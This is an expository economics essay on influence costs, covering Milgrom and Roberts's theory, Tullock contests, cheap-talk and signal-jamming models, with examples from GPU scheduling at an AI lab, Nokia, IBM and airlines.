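# Influence costs: lobbying and internal politics as a price of central authority

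## Firms, central authority and the cost of internal lobbying

Influence costs are the losses an organization bears because its members work to sway the decisions of the people in charge. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the idea in the late 1980s as part of the economic study of why firms exist, how they are run and what limits their scope. It applies wherever one authority can decide who gets money, jobs or approval, so ministries, universities and laboratories have influence costs too.

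A recent example is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where about 150 researchers share several thousand GPUs, the processors that train AI models. At any moment, they request two to three times the supply. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an October 2026 account by the institute's infrastructure team, describes an old system that ran jobs by priority label and let researchers protect some of them from interruption. Eventually every scheduled job was labelled HIGH, so the labels no longer showed which jobs were more important. Some researchers ran empty jobs to hold GPUs until they needed them. On-call engineers spent most of their ticket time negotiating the shutdown of protected jobs on faulty machines. The team then tried giving important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever the project had nothing ready to run.

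Ai2 calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest overuse a shared resource. That seems right for the parked jobs, since a researcher who parks a job persuades nobody. An inflated label is closer to lobbying, because it benefits the researcher only by swaying a decision about who goes first. Larger laboratories have similar quarrels. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the most intense conversations inside the company are about dividing computing power among teams, and Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that executives step in personally. Some of that talk is surely useful, because a team often knows better than its managers what it could do with more machines. The term influence activity covers any effort by a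 member to sway a decision for private benefit, useful or not.

### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) addressed economists who described prices as coordinating the economy, with labour and materials moving to wherever they earn most. That description fails inside a firm, where a workman who moves to another department usually goes because somebody has told him to. Coase asked why, if prices can coordinate the economy, anyone should have the power to allocate machines or budgets by command.

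Coase's explanation for firms was that using prices is costly. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees, for pay, to follow the employer's directions within limits. This suits work whose details the buyer cannot specify in advance. Economists now speak of transaction costs, a broad term for the expense of planning, negotiating, revising and enforcing an arrangement, together with any loss from a poor one.

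Coase asked why, if command saves money, one big firm does not produce everything. He suggested that the cost of organizing each extra transaction may rise as a firm grows, that the person in charge may put resources to worse uses, and that some inputs may cost a large firm more. The first two suggestions amount to saying that management gets worse with size, without explaining why. Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, states that an adequate theory must define what it means for a transaction to lie within one firm. It must also find both a benefit and a drawback in bringing the transaction there, because a theory without a drawback predicts a single gigantic firm.

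### Bargaining in markets, authority in firms

Milgrom and Roberts proposed such a drawback in "Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity", their chapter in Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They define a firm by its central authority, the top decision makers who have broad rights to intervene in lower-level decisions and whose own decisions are rarely open to interference from others. This authority, or headquarters, has discretion, meaning that it can decide case by case without being bound by a rule set in advance.

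Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's rival theory defines the firm by who owns its physical assets. Milgrom and Roberts object that consulting, accounting and software firms own little of importance beyond the working relationships among their staff, so a theory about assets either doesn't apply to such firms or sets no limit on their size. Their own definition doesn't draw a sharp line either, because courts and regulators also intervene in business. They use a polluting plant as an example. A court, a government agency and the company's head office can each order the plant to stop work, but the head office can also replace its manager. The head office also learns more through ordinary conversation, and it can reward or punish individual employees, while a court mostly threatens the company's funds. Courts and agencies must also justify their actions by some rule. The difference is one of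 degree, though Milgrom and Roberts think it is sometimes large enough to count as a difference in kind.

In this comparison, the costs of using markets are the costs of bargaining. Milgrom and Roberts argue that if short-term bargains cost nothing to strike, trade between independent parties would be fully efficient, and no headquarters could improve on it. A short-term bargain is one that covers a period for which all the relevant information is already available. Their claim went against the leading theory of the time, Oliver Williamson's, which attributed the problems of markets mainly to specialized assets, investments that lose much of their value outside one business relationship.

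The standard example was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. By the usual account, Fisher refused in the 1920s to build plants next to those of General Motors, for fear that its customer would squeeze its prices once the plants stood there. Milgrom and Roberts reply that General Motors could have paid part of the construction cost at the outset, enough to make up for what Fisher expected to lose later. When later came, the two would still have settled on the best delivery schedule and quality standards, because by assumption settling costs nothing. The squeeze affects who gets how much of the gain, and money paid in advance can correct that. (Gibbons notes that later research has turned up facts that sit badly with the simple version of the Fisher story. The argument does not need the story to be true.)

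The result assumes that the parties care only about expected wealth and have enough cash to make the payments. It also assumes that they foresee how a current deal will affect later bargaining, agree on how likely future events are, and have the same relevant information. Real traders rarely meet all these conditions, so the result is best used to locate the problem, since a market that fails under them fails in the bargaining.

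Bargaining goes wrong easily. Suppose two people divide a dollar by each naming a demand, and both get nothing if the demands total more than a dollar. If each demands the whole dollar, both get nothing, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand. A second competing seller removes nearly all of this danger. Specialized assets therefore matter, because they leave one buyer facing one seller. Bargainers also bluff about what a thing is worth to them, and they pay for information that is useful only for winning a better price.

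De Beers, whose selling organization supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's diamonds in 1980, eliminated most of the haggling over stones. It sorted them, made up a box for each buyer and set a non-negotiable price. A buyer could point out a misgraded stone, but anyone who refused a box was not invited to later sales. This spared both sides the expense of appraising every stone to bargain over it. Milgrom and Roberts regard the system as a step away from the market and towards central authority, and they compare the buyer's one remaining option, refusing the box, to an employee's right to quit.

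Authority, then, can save a good deal of bargaining. But Gibbons points out that the theory in which a merger ends wasteful haggling explained little about what happened within General Motors after Fisher became one of its divisions. Milgrom and Roberts focus on this internal life of the firm, where a division head who can no longer haggle with a customer over price can still press headquarters for capital, staff and favourable internal prices.

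### Misuse of authority and influence costs

Some of the costs of authority come from the people who hold it. Managers may meddle because managing is their job, or because they wrongly believe they can help. They may have favourites. Milgrom and Roberts imagine a park commissioner deciding whether the empty lot beside a cousin's apartment building should become a park. Managers may also take bribes. A bribe itself only transfers money, so the economic loss comes from contracts that go to worse suppliers, sound projects that an official blocks because nobody paid, and reduced trust.

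Some problems with central authority come from flaws in the decision maker's incentives, judgment or character. An organization can reduce these, at least in principle, by appointing honest and capable people and giving them a stake in the results. Influence costs would remain, because headquarters relies on others for much of what it knows, and the employees who hold the information are often the ones the decision will affect. Headquarters also can't credibly promise to ignore them, since it will want to use any useful information they provide. Employees therefore still have reason to lobby an honest and able manager, perhaps more than a stubborn one who never listens.

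Milgrom and Roberts divide influence costs into three kinds:

- **Time and effort.** Employees build up their credentials at the expense of their present job, try to find out what is on the agenda, and prepare defences against colleagues who may want their budget. At Ai2 the engineers' hours of negotiation belong here.
- **Worse decisions.** People withhold or shade what they report, and headquarters chooses on poorer information. Ai2's team recalls an anecdote about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilization. Users added infinite loops to their code, and the machines looked busy.
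- **Losses from prevention.** An organization may restrict who can speak to decision makers, or tie promotion and pay to fixed criteria. It then forgoes some good investments, puts less qualified people in key posts and leaves information unused. These are costs of influence even when nobody is lobbying, because without the threat of lobbying the organization would not have adopted the rules.

The last kind of cost makes influence costs hard to see from outside. An organization with little visible lobbying may have little internal politics, or it may be losing a lot through the rules that suppress lobbying. Counting hours spent in meetings would not distinguish these cases.

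### The founding texts and rent-seeking

Three publications set out the theory. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argues that when changing jobs is costly, an efficient contract will usually not compensate workers for everything that happens after they join. Workers therefore care about later decisions and waste time trying to influence them. Milgrom concludes that a well-designed organization limits discretion, above all over decisions that matter a great deal to particular employees and very little to the organization. An example would be which of two teams gets the better offices.

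Milgrom and Roberts's joint article of the same year, in the *American Journal of Sociology*, added that members with a personal stake in a decision are the only ones with direct access to facts needed to make it, so shutting them out deprives the decision maker of that information. The article also considered how promotion criteria, pay and limits on communication might reduce influence activity without losing too much of what employees know.

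The 1990 chapter extended the subject from the inside of the organization to its boundary. It weighed influence costs against bargaining costs to address Coase's question about the size of firms, and it also applied the argument to government. Although the chapter was the last of the three works to be published, Berkeley issued a working-paper version, Milgrom and Roberts's *Bargaining and Influence Costs and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1987), in February 1987, before either of the other two had appeared in a journal. Stanford issued its working-paper version, *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1988), a year later.

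Economists already had a theory of lobbying when these texts appeared. Gordon Tullock in 1967, Anne Krueger in 1974 and Richard Posner in 1975 had argued that tariffs, regulations and monopoly franchises impose costs beyond the price distortions they cause. Such measures create rents, which are gains beyond what is needed to keep the recipient in place, and firms and citizens spend real resources on capturing them. Milgrom and Roberts accept this mechanism but reject the presumption, which they find in an essay by James Buchanan, that rents lead to waste only when a government has created them. On their view, any centralization of authority has this effect, in a company as much as in a state, and one has to weigh the waste against whatever the centralization achieves. By this reasoning, the existence of lobbying in government does not settle whether government should withdraw.

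The term "rent seeking" can mislead here, because Gibbons uses it for the theory in which independent firms haggle wastefully and a merger stops the haggling. Struggles over rents thus occur both within firms and between them. Moving a firm's boundary changes who must be won over and how.

Milgrom and Roberts give examples from the public sector but no measurements. They suggest that American courts had come to act like discretionary authorities by accepting novel legal arguments more often, and that this drew lawyers and executives into costly litigation. They also suggest that caps on damages make sense because they lower the stakes. They credit constitutional limits on the English crown after the Glorious Revolution with large economic gains, and think that union contracts governing layoffs may make firms more efficient in a similar way.

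People also lobby over the rules. Milgrom and Roberts think this need not add much to influence costs if the rules are set well before they apply, while nobody can yet tell whom they will favour, and are slow and difficult to change. Ai2's new system only partly meets these conditions. Its leaders now divide GPU time among research efforts before the jobs exist, so researchers no longer argue over the daily queue. But researchers still know which project is theirs when the budget is set, so they can tell which allocations would favour them.

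## Why employees lobby and why an honest boss cannot ignore it

Employees have reason to lobby when a decision will leave them better or worse off and they can't easily escape the result. Milgrom's 1988 argument begins with the cost of changing jobs. If a worker could move to an equally good job at no cost, a manager who gave this worker a dull assignment would have to raise the pay or find a replacement. The worker would lose nothing either way, and so would have no reason to lobby. In practice, moving takes time and money, and some of what people know is useful only to their present employer. A worker who would lose $10,000 by moving will put up with any decision that does less than $10,000 of damage, and so can lose up to that much from a manager's decision.

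Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, similarly assumes that managers who depend on each other's decisions have to go on working together, at least for a while. Otherwise a manager who disliked a colleague's choices could look for another partner instead of trying to change the colleague's mind.

### Why contracts leave something to fight over

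On Milgrom's account, an efficient contract usually won't include extra pay for whoever gets the dull assignment, even though such pay could in principle remove the stakes and workers would surely like the protection. Ordinary reasoning about insurance shows how this can be true.

Suppose a worker's satisfaction equals the square root of salary, in thousands of dollars, plus one point for a pleasant assignment. Each extra dollar then adds slightly less satisfaction than the one before. Pleasant and dull assignments are equally likely, and the employer can afford to pay $100,000 on average. With a flat salary, satisfaction is 11 in the pleasant assignment and 10 in the dull one, for an average of 10.5. To make the two assignments equally attractive, the employer would have to pay about $90,000 for the pleasant one and $110,000 for the dull one, and satisfaction would be 10.49 in both. A worker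 who doesn't yet know the assignment therefore slightly prefers the flat salary. Dull work lowers satisfaction but doesn't make an extra dollar more useful, so compensating for it makes income uneven and slightly lowers average satisfaction.

Once workers know their assignments, someone with the dull assignment and the flat salary would give up as much as $19,000 a year to switch. If workers lost nothing by leaving, the flat salary would not last, because those with dull assignments would quit and hope for a better assignment elsewhere. When leaving would mean a large loss, they stay, and a contract that suited everybody at the start leaves some better off than others.

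Lobbying also requires a decision-maker who can be swayed. If assignments rotate by a fixed timetable, the losers can complain but have little to gain by it. If a manager assigns them at discretion, a benefit worth $19,000 goes to whoever is more persuasive, even though the manager may hardly care which of two competent people gets it. Milgrom advises limiting discretion over such decisions because a careful choice gains the organization almost nothing, while the competition to sway it may use up a lot of working time.

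Airline routes seem to fit this description. The Star Tribune reports that American Airlines investigated flight attendants who had used their seniority to claim desirable routes and then sold them to junior colleagues, for $200 on average. A year later, United Airlines found its own cabin crew doing the same. The price roughly indicates what a better route is worth to an attendant, while the airline presumably cares little which qualified attendant works on it. Attendants bid for assignments in order of seniority, so they have no supervisor to win over. The airlines object to the resale, and United has threatened to fire people for it, but the $200 passes from one attendant to another and the trade takes little time. If a supervisor chose the crews by judgment, attendants might put a similar value of effort into winning the supervisor over, and nobody would receive that value.

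### How much a contest can waste

A model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 gives a rough idea of the possible waste. In a Tullock contest, *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning equals that rival's share of the total effort. Someone who supplies a quarter of the effort wins a quarter of the time. Losers don't get their effort back. If one rival spends *x* and all the others together spend *X*, that rival can expect to gain

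*V* · *x* / (*x* + *X*) − *x*.

It pays to add effort until one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly one unit. This happens when *V* · *X* / (*x* + *X*)² = 1. If the rivals are all alike they will all spend the same, so *X* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*².

With a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Four rivals spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but the total approaches the full value of the prize.

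The rivals would do better if they all spent less. Two who spent 1 each would still have even chances, and each could expect to gain 49. But a rival who expects the other to spend 1 does best by spending 9, which wins nine times out of ten and brings an expected gain of 81. Spending 25 each is the only outcome that neither has a reason to change, and it leaves each with an expected gain of just 25.

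By the same calculation, if ten attendants at the airline competed for a supervisor's favour over a route worth $200, they would together spend $180 worth of effort.

People also misjudge how effective their own efforts are. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) studies rivals who all overrate the effect of their own effort and judge everyone else's correctly. The last column of the table applies the paper's condition to rivals who think each unit of their own effort counts as one and a half units.

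| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent on a prize of 100 | Total if all are overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 48 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 89 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 122 |

When only two overconfident rivals compete, each feels likely to win and eases off slightly. In a larger group, each still expects to lose but overestimates how much a little more effort would help, and ten of them together spend more than the prize is worth. Laboratory subjects also usually spend more than the standard formula predicts, and sometimes more than the value of the prize. Overconfidence can't explain this when there are only two players, because it lowers their spending. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also cite a study of Washington lobbyists, which found that high-status lobbyists tend to overrate their achievements and success.

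The formula makes the strong assumptions that a fixed number of rivals are equally able, value the prize equally and care only about their average gain. It also assumes that each unit of effort has the same cost and that each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. The waste can be greater if the outcome is more sensitive to effort, for example if outspending a single opponent two to one wins four times in five instead of two times in three. At that sensitivity or above, rivals use up the whole prize on average, according to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

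The assumption that effort has a constant cost is doubtful for employees. Powell points out that people who make time for lobbying drop their least useful tasks first, so a little lobbying may cost the organization very little. The cost of effort can also change how the waste depends on the stakes. In the standard contest, the wasted fraction is the same for small and large prizes. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) examines contests with many entrants and an element of luck, in which cost rises with the square of effort. In these contests the wasted fraction grows with the size of the award, and above some threshold the effort costs more than the awards are worth.

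Most importantly for an organization, the formula treats all effort as waste. It leaves out anything the decision maker learns from the rivals' efforts and any useful work they do to impress the decision maker. De Janvry and colleagues note in *Influence Activities and Bureaucratic Behavior* that Milgrom and Roberts count extra effort on tasks the boss can see as productive influence activity. The figures in the table therefore show how large the losses could be in a contest over something like office space, but they would overstate the losses in a contest that also brought out good work or useful facts.

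### Why the boss listens anyway

In their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts grant that managers can sometimes stop lobbying by ignoring attempts to sway them and, if people keep trying, punishing them severely. They assume that organizations do this whenever they can, so influence costs are the costs that remain afterward.

Punishment works well enough against forged sales figures, but it is much less useful when an engineer tells headquarters that the team needs more machines, because the request may be both self-serving and correct. If everyone who knows the facts has a stake in the decision, as Milgrom and Roberts assume, a manager who punished every self-interested report would stop hearing the facts.

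Another drawback of ignoring people is that managers won't want to go through with it. A manager may sincerely intend to disregard a certain kind of information so that employees stop spending time producing it. But once they have produced it, that time is gone. The manager can now affect only the quality of the decision, which the information will improve. Employees can foresee this commitment problem, so they don't believe a promise to ignore them.

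### The promotion model

Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a promotion. Managers would like to motivate their staff by promising the better job to whoever is most productive. But by the time they choose, the work is done, and they would rather promote whoever seems best qualified for the new job, judging by training and other credentials. Employees foresee this and build up their credentials in hours they could have spent on their current work.

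Some invented figures show how the loss arises. Two employees on fixed salaries each have 100 spare hours during the year. An hour of current work earns the firm $50. An hour on a management course is worth $20 to the firm if the employee gets the promotion, because it makes them better at the new job, and nothing otherwise. If both spend all their spare hours on current work, the firm earns $10,000.

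Suppose that one of them works and the other takes the course. At the end of the year, the firm keeps the $5,000 that the first employee earned, whomever it promotes. Promoting the employee who took the course brings in another $2,000, so that employee gets the job. Both can foresee this, and whoever studied an hour less than the other would lose, so both spend all 100 hours on the course. The firm gives up $10,000 worth of work to get a manager who is worth $2,000 more, a net loss of $8,000.

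In this example the managers choose correctly between the candidates, and nobody deceives them. Both employees took the course, and it would make either of them a better manager. The loss therefore doesn't depend on distorted reports, which are a separate problem. It would remain even if the training were worth more than the work. If each hour of the course were worth $60 to the firm, it would want one employee to take the course and the other to keep working. Both would still take it, and the firm would lose $5,000 worth of work from the one it didn't promote.

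Powell mentions that some employees also build credentials by seeking outside job offers to convince their managers that they deserve promotion. An employee can protect a good record by avoiding risks. Milgrom and Roberts, citing Bengt Holmström, note that managers who worry about how their superiors will judge them may pass up risky but profitable investments because a failure would hurt their careers.

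If the firm put its promise in a contract, a court would have to decide who had been the most productive. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, explains why that is difficult. An employee's total contribution includes everything the employer values, and usually nobody can measure all of that well enough for a court. A contract therefore has to reward something narrower, such as the quantity produced. In Gibbons's simplest case, an employee has two useful tasks and the measure reflects only one, so a contract based on the measure gives no incentive to do the other. A firm that bound itself to promote whoever sold the most would put an end to the courses, but its staff would also have less reason to help each other or look after existing customers.

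Managers could also give up the right to make exceptions, but that right is much of what makes central authority useful. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that as long as headquarters keeps the right to step in wherever this would help, it can't commit itself. People may go on lobbying even after a decision, because the same authority can reverse it. Milgrom and Roberts quote George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, who called Washington "a seething debating society in which the debate never stops". Shultz was contrasting Washington with companies and universities, but they think companies have the same trouble.

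### When a promise can hold

The claim that commitment is impossible goes too far, though, because firms promote people repeatedly and employees remember what happened last time. Economists use the term relational contract for an agreement that no court can enforce but the parties keep because they value what comes later.

Gibbons presents a model of such an agreement in which an employer promises a bonus for good work. Both sides can see whether the work was good, but a court can't. An employer who refuses to pay keeps the money once, and the two sides never cooperate again. Paying is the better choice as long as

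*B* ≤ (*S* − *U*) / *r*.

Here *B* is the bonus, and *S* is the value of the employee's work in each later period, minus the cost of effort. *U* is what the employee could get elsewhere, and *r* is the rate at which both sides discount the future. In words, the gain from breaking the promise must not exceed the present value of everything the relationship is still expected to produce.

The promotion example passes this test. The firm would gain $2,000 once by breaking its promise, then lose $8,000 in every later year because its employees would go back to taking courses. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those losses are worth $80,000 today. A firm that fills such a job every year should therefore keep its word, and if its employees understand this, they will do their work instead of taking courses.

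Some firms keep informal promises of this kind for a long time. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of traits such as the worker's cooperation and dependability. A lot of money for both sides depended on that opinion, which no court could check. A 1975 case study described the system, and Gibbons reported that it was still in use in 2009.

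The promise breaks down more easily when the job comes up rarely. If the firm fills it once every ten years, the later losses in the example are worth only about $5,000 today, and a slightly larger temptation would be enough to break the promise. It also breaks down if the managers expect to leave soon or the firm may not survive, since they have less reason to care about later years.

Managers are more tempted to break their promise to promote the most productive candidate when the job is important. If that candidate were quite unsuited to the new position and choosing someone else would save the firm $300,000, almost any manager would choose someone else, and it would be hard to call that wrong. The promise could include exceptions for such cases, but then managers would have to decide which cases counted, and employees would again have reason to build credentials in the hope of being an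 exception. Gibbons raises a similar difficulty about bonuses, where the parties need a shared understanding of what counts as good performance. Colleagues also have to notice when managers break the promise. If nobody can say for certain who was most productive, managers can promote the best-qualified candidate and claim to have kept it.

A promise to disregard credentials is easiest to keep for minor jobs, where headquarters gives up little by keeping it. It is weakest for the top jobs, which employees also want the most. A firm can't get the benefit of such a promise just by announcing it. Gibbons argues that relational contracts sometimes have to develop within a firm over time, which may be one reason similar firms perform differently for years.

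### Handing the decision to someone else

If managers can't trust themselves to keep the promise, they might give the decision to someone who isn't tempted to break it. That person would need different goals from headquarters, because a delegate who also wanted the best-qualified person in the new job would make the same choice, and employees would take the same courses. A supervisor whose pay depends on the team's current output would care less about credentials, but might prefer to keep the most productive member on the team.

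Another possibility is to keep the boss too busy to investigate much. Gibbons describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into investigating possible projects. A boss who has investigated picks the project that is best for the boss. One who hasn't approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because it is better than nothing and the boss can't tell which other project would be. Giving the boss more to do elsewhere makes investigating harder, so the boss does less of it. The subordinate then investigates more, because the subordinate has a better chance of getting the final say. By the same logic, a boss with no time to study the candidates' credentials can't be swayed by them. The drawback is that the recommendations will suit the subordinate, and employees now have reason to lobby the subordinate instead.

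A more basic difficulty with delegation inside a firm is that headquarters can take the decision back. Gibbons describes control below the top of an organization as something the boss lends. Handing the decision to a computer program has the same problem if headquarters can rewrite the program. Gibbons points to case studies of decentralized companies, including the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon, that tightened control over their units when circumstances changed.

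Gibbons gives the example of a company that owns a product-development lab. Some of the lab's inventions would add to the company's profits, some would reduce them slightly by competing with its existing products, and some would do serious damage. The lab benefits whenever one of its products reaches the market, and its staff may work much harder if the company promises to sell the slightly harmful ones as well. Once such a product exists, however, the company would rather shelve it. As with the bonus, the company will keep its promise only if the loss from selling the product does not exceed the present value of continued cooperation.

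Selling the lab would transfer control permanently, because the former owner could no longer overrule it. But the lab would then be tempted to market the seriously damaging products too, and would have to promise not to. Which arrangement works better depends on whether the owner or the lab would gain less from breaking its promise.

In 1984 IBM's headquarters took back some of the authority it had given its personal computer division in Boca Raton, Florida. According to a study that Powell quotes, the head of the division then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, "taking care of internal political and operational issues" and getting approval for decisions, while others handled many of the details in Boca Raton. Some of that time was presumably ordinary business, but Powell thinks the change increased influence activity. IBM later changed the division's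 reporting lines, which in Powell's account left less room for internal politics but also led IBM to lose its early lead in personal computers.

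## How lobbying distorts the information that decisions rest on

Executives can't easily avoid relying on people with a stake in their decisions. The engineers who hope to build a new product usually know best what it will cost. A consultant would have no stake in the answer but, as Powell points out, would lack an insider's access to information. Executives therefore have to judge how much to believe the people they ask.

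Decision makers can end up badly informed. At Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, middle managers knew for years that the company's Symbian operating system was failing but sent optimistic reports to their superiors, according to research by Vuori and Huy that McEntire (2024) cites in *Dysmemic Pressure*.

Economists have mostly studied bosses who know what their subordinates want and allow for it, rather than gullible bosses, who would easily explain such cases. Even in these models, the organization loses information or working time, depending on how people try to persuade the boss.

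### Reports that headquarters cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied reports that nobody can verify. In the simplest version, which economists call cheap talk, a report also takes no money or effort to make. A sender knows some fact and makes a report to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver can't commit in advance to a particular response.

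Suppose a division knows how much money a project needs, while headquarters knows only that every amount between zero and $10 million is equally likely. Headquarters wants to provide exactly what the project needs, and the division always wants $1 million more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one it wants. Disagreement here means the distance between the decision a unit wants and the one headquarters would make on the same facts. Researchers who build on Crawford and Sobel's work usually call it the sender's bias. In this example it is 0.1 when the $10 million range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

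Divisions won't keep reporting the exact amounts they need honestly in this situation. If headquarters believed every request, a division that needed $4 million would ask for $5 million. If headquarters took $1 million off each request, the same division would ask for $6 million. The division would add back whatever headquarters subtracts, plus another million.

A division can report truthfully if it only has to say whether its need is below or above $3 million. Headquarters responds with the middle of the reported range, so it provides $1.5 million after a low report and $6.5 million after a high one. A division that needs $2 million would like $3 million, which is closer to $1.5 million than to $6.5 million, so it truthfully reports a low need. One that needs $3.5 million would like $4.5 million, which is closer to $6.5 million, so it truthfully reports a high need. The first division would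 like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available would bring it an extra $5 million, which is far more than it wants.

The dividing line has to be at the point where the division doesn't care which report it makes. Call the line *c* and the disagreement *b*. The two budgets are then *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. A division exactly on the line wants *c* + *b*, and it is indifferent if this is halfway between the two budgets:

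*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*) / 4, which gives *c* = (1 − 4*b*) / 2.

With a disagreement of 0.1, the line is at 0.3. The line moves down as disagreement grows, and reaches zero when disagreement is 0.25. From that point on, the division would give a high report however low its need, so it can't say anything credible.

Smaller disagreement allows finer reports. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. So *n* ranges fit only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table gives the most informative reports possible at several levels of disagreement. The typical error is the square root of headquarters' average squared error.

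| Disagreement | Distinct reports | Dividing lines | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |

The ranges are narrow for low needs and wide for high ones, because headquarters has more reason to believe a division that admits it needs little. Even a disagreement of 0.01, or $100,000 in the example, leaves a typical error of nearly $600,000.

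The division gains nothing from exaggerating, because headquarters allows for it correctly and the average budget equals the average need. In the example with a disagreement of 0.1, the division's average loss is about four times what it would be if it could bind itself to tell the truth. Headquarters would also do better to let the division set its own budget. The division would overspend by $1 million every time, but headquarters' typical error when it sets the budget is $1.8 million. Headquarters would then have to leave the division's decision alone, which is difficult for the reasons already given.

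The table is a best case. The model always has another outcome in which the division's reports mean nothing and headquarters ignores them, so neither has a reason to behave differently. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for concentrating on the most informative outcome, and Wolitzky describes later work that partly supports this. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such outcomes exist, and supplied a correct one.)

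The division in the example already knows what the project needs, but *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) studies a sender who must first spend resources to learn the facts. It finds that the sender then passes on everything learned, because nobody would spend resources on a precise estimate if headquarters will believe only "low" or "high". Headquarters still lacks the precise estimate, but the division isn't hiding it, because nobody made one.

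People with a strong interest in the outcome can sometimes make credible comparisons even when their praise is not credible. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants to make a sale, so the buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both products are excellent. But the seller earns the same from either product, and so gains nothing by naming the worse one as better. An honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides benefit. A division that would be equally happy with either of two projects could advise headquarters in the same way. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, since even a slight private preference for one option might determine what the sender recommends.

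### Tilting evidence that everyone sees

Much lobbying takes more effort than naming a figure. People look for facts that support their case, leave out others, and spend time on a presentation that is accurate but one-sided. Powell's model concerns this kind of activity. Two managers depend on each other, and both care about two decisions. The model has five steps:

1. The managers agree on who will control each decision.
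2. Each chooses how much effort to put into tilting the evidence. Neither can see the other's choice, and neither yet knows the facts.
3. Both see the same evidence, which reflects the true facts, the managers' efforts and random error.
4. Whoever controls a decision takes it.
5. Both managers bear the consequences.

In Powell's example, one manager supplies the parts for a product and another sells it. Both want it to succeed, but the supplier wants the marketing to stress durability, while the seller prefers novelty. Neither is sure what customers want. If the seller controls the campaign, the supplier may try to change the wording of focus group questions.

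Powell finds that a manager's effort equals

*N* · *a* · *D* · *p*.

*N* is the number of decisions the manager doesn't control, and *a* is how much the manager cares about them. *D* is the disagreement between the two managers, and *p* is the weight the decision maker gives to the evidence, from 0 to 1. Each unit of effort shifts the evidence by one unit and so moves a decision by *p*. The value of this move depends on how far the decision is from what the manager wants and how much the manager cares. Effort lowers the manager's utility by half the square of the effort, so each further unit lowers it by more than the last. Managers add effort until another unit would lose them as much as it gains.

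Suppose the seller controls the campaign and the supplier wants it 4 points closer to durability. If *N* and *a* are both 1 and the evidence gets half the weight, the supplier's effort is 1 × 1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2. The focus groups then overstate support for durability by 2 points. The seller knows the supplier's interests, so it works out the size of the tilt and subtracts it. On average, the campaign is the same as if nobody had slanted the questions.

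The supplier would lose by stopping. The seller can't see the effort, so it would go on subtracting 2 from results that were now accurate. With half the weight on the evidence, the campaign would then be 5 points from what the supplier wants instead of 4. By the model's formulas, the supplier would save 2 in effort and lose 4.5 from a worse campaign. It wouldn't help for the seller to trust the results either, because a supplier who expected to be trusted would put in 1.6 units of effort, and the seller wouldn't correct for it.

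Economists call efforts to bias evidence that everyone sees "signal jamming." These efforts continue even when the audience allows for them. Powell quotes Cyert and March, who wrote in 1963 that a theory with biased communication must also include "interpretive adjustment" by the listener. In Powell's model the listener adjusts perfectly, so the decision is not distorted, but the supplier still spends working time on lobbying.

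Decision makers give evidence more weight when it is precise or when they knew little beforehand, and the more weight they give it, the more worthwhile it is to tilt. If better focus groups raised the weight from a half to three quarters, the supplier's effort would rise from 2 to 3 and its cost from 2 to 4.5. An organization that improves its evidence may therefore get more lobbying over how people collect and present it. Closing the channel would reduce the weight and the effort to zero, but the decision maker would have only earlier knowledge to go on.

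The stakes also matter more in Powell's model than in cheap talk. In the budget example, a division that cared twice as much about its budget would still make the same two reports, because reporting takes no effort. In Powell's model, a manager who cares twice as much puts in twice the effort, which quadruples the cost.

### Distortions that headquarters cannot undo

In Powell's model, managers waste time on lobbying but don't make decisions worse, because Powell explicitly assumes that their effort shifts the evidence by a predictable amount and adds no further uncertainty. In their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts accept that decision makers can sometimes undo distortions by considering people's incentives. But they expect decisions to suffer if those incentives are unclear, or if the facts are too complex to infer from a report.

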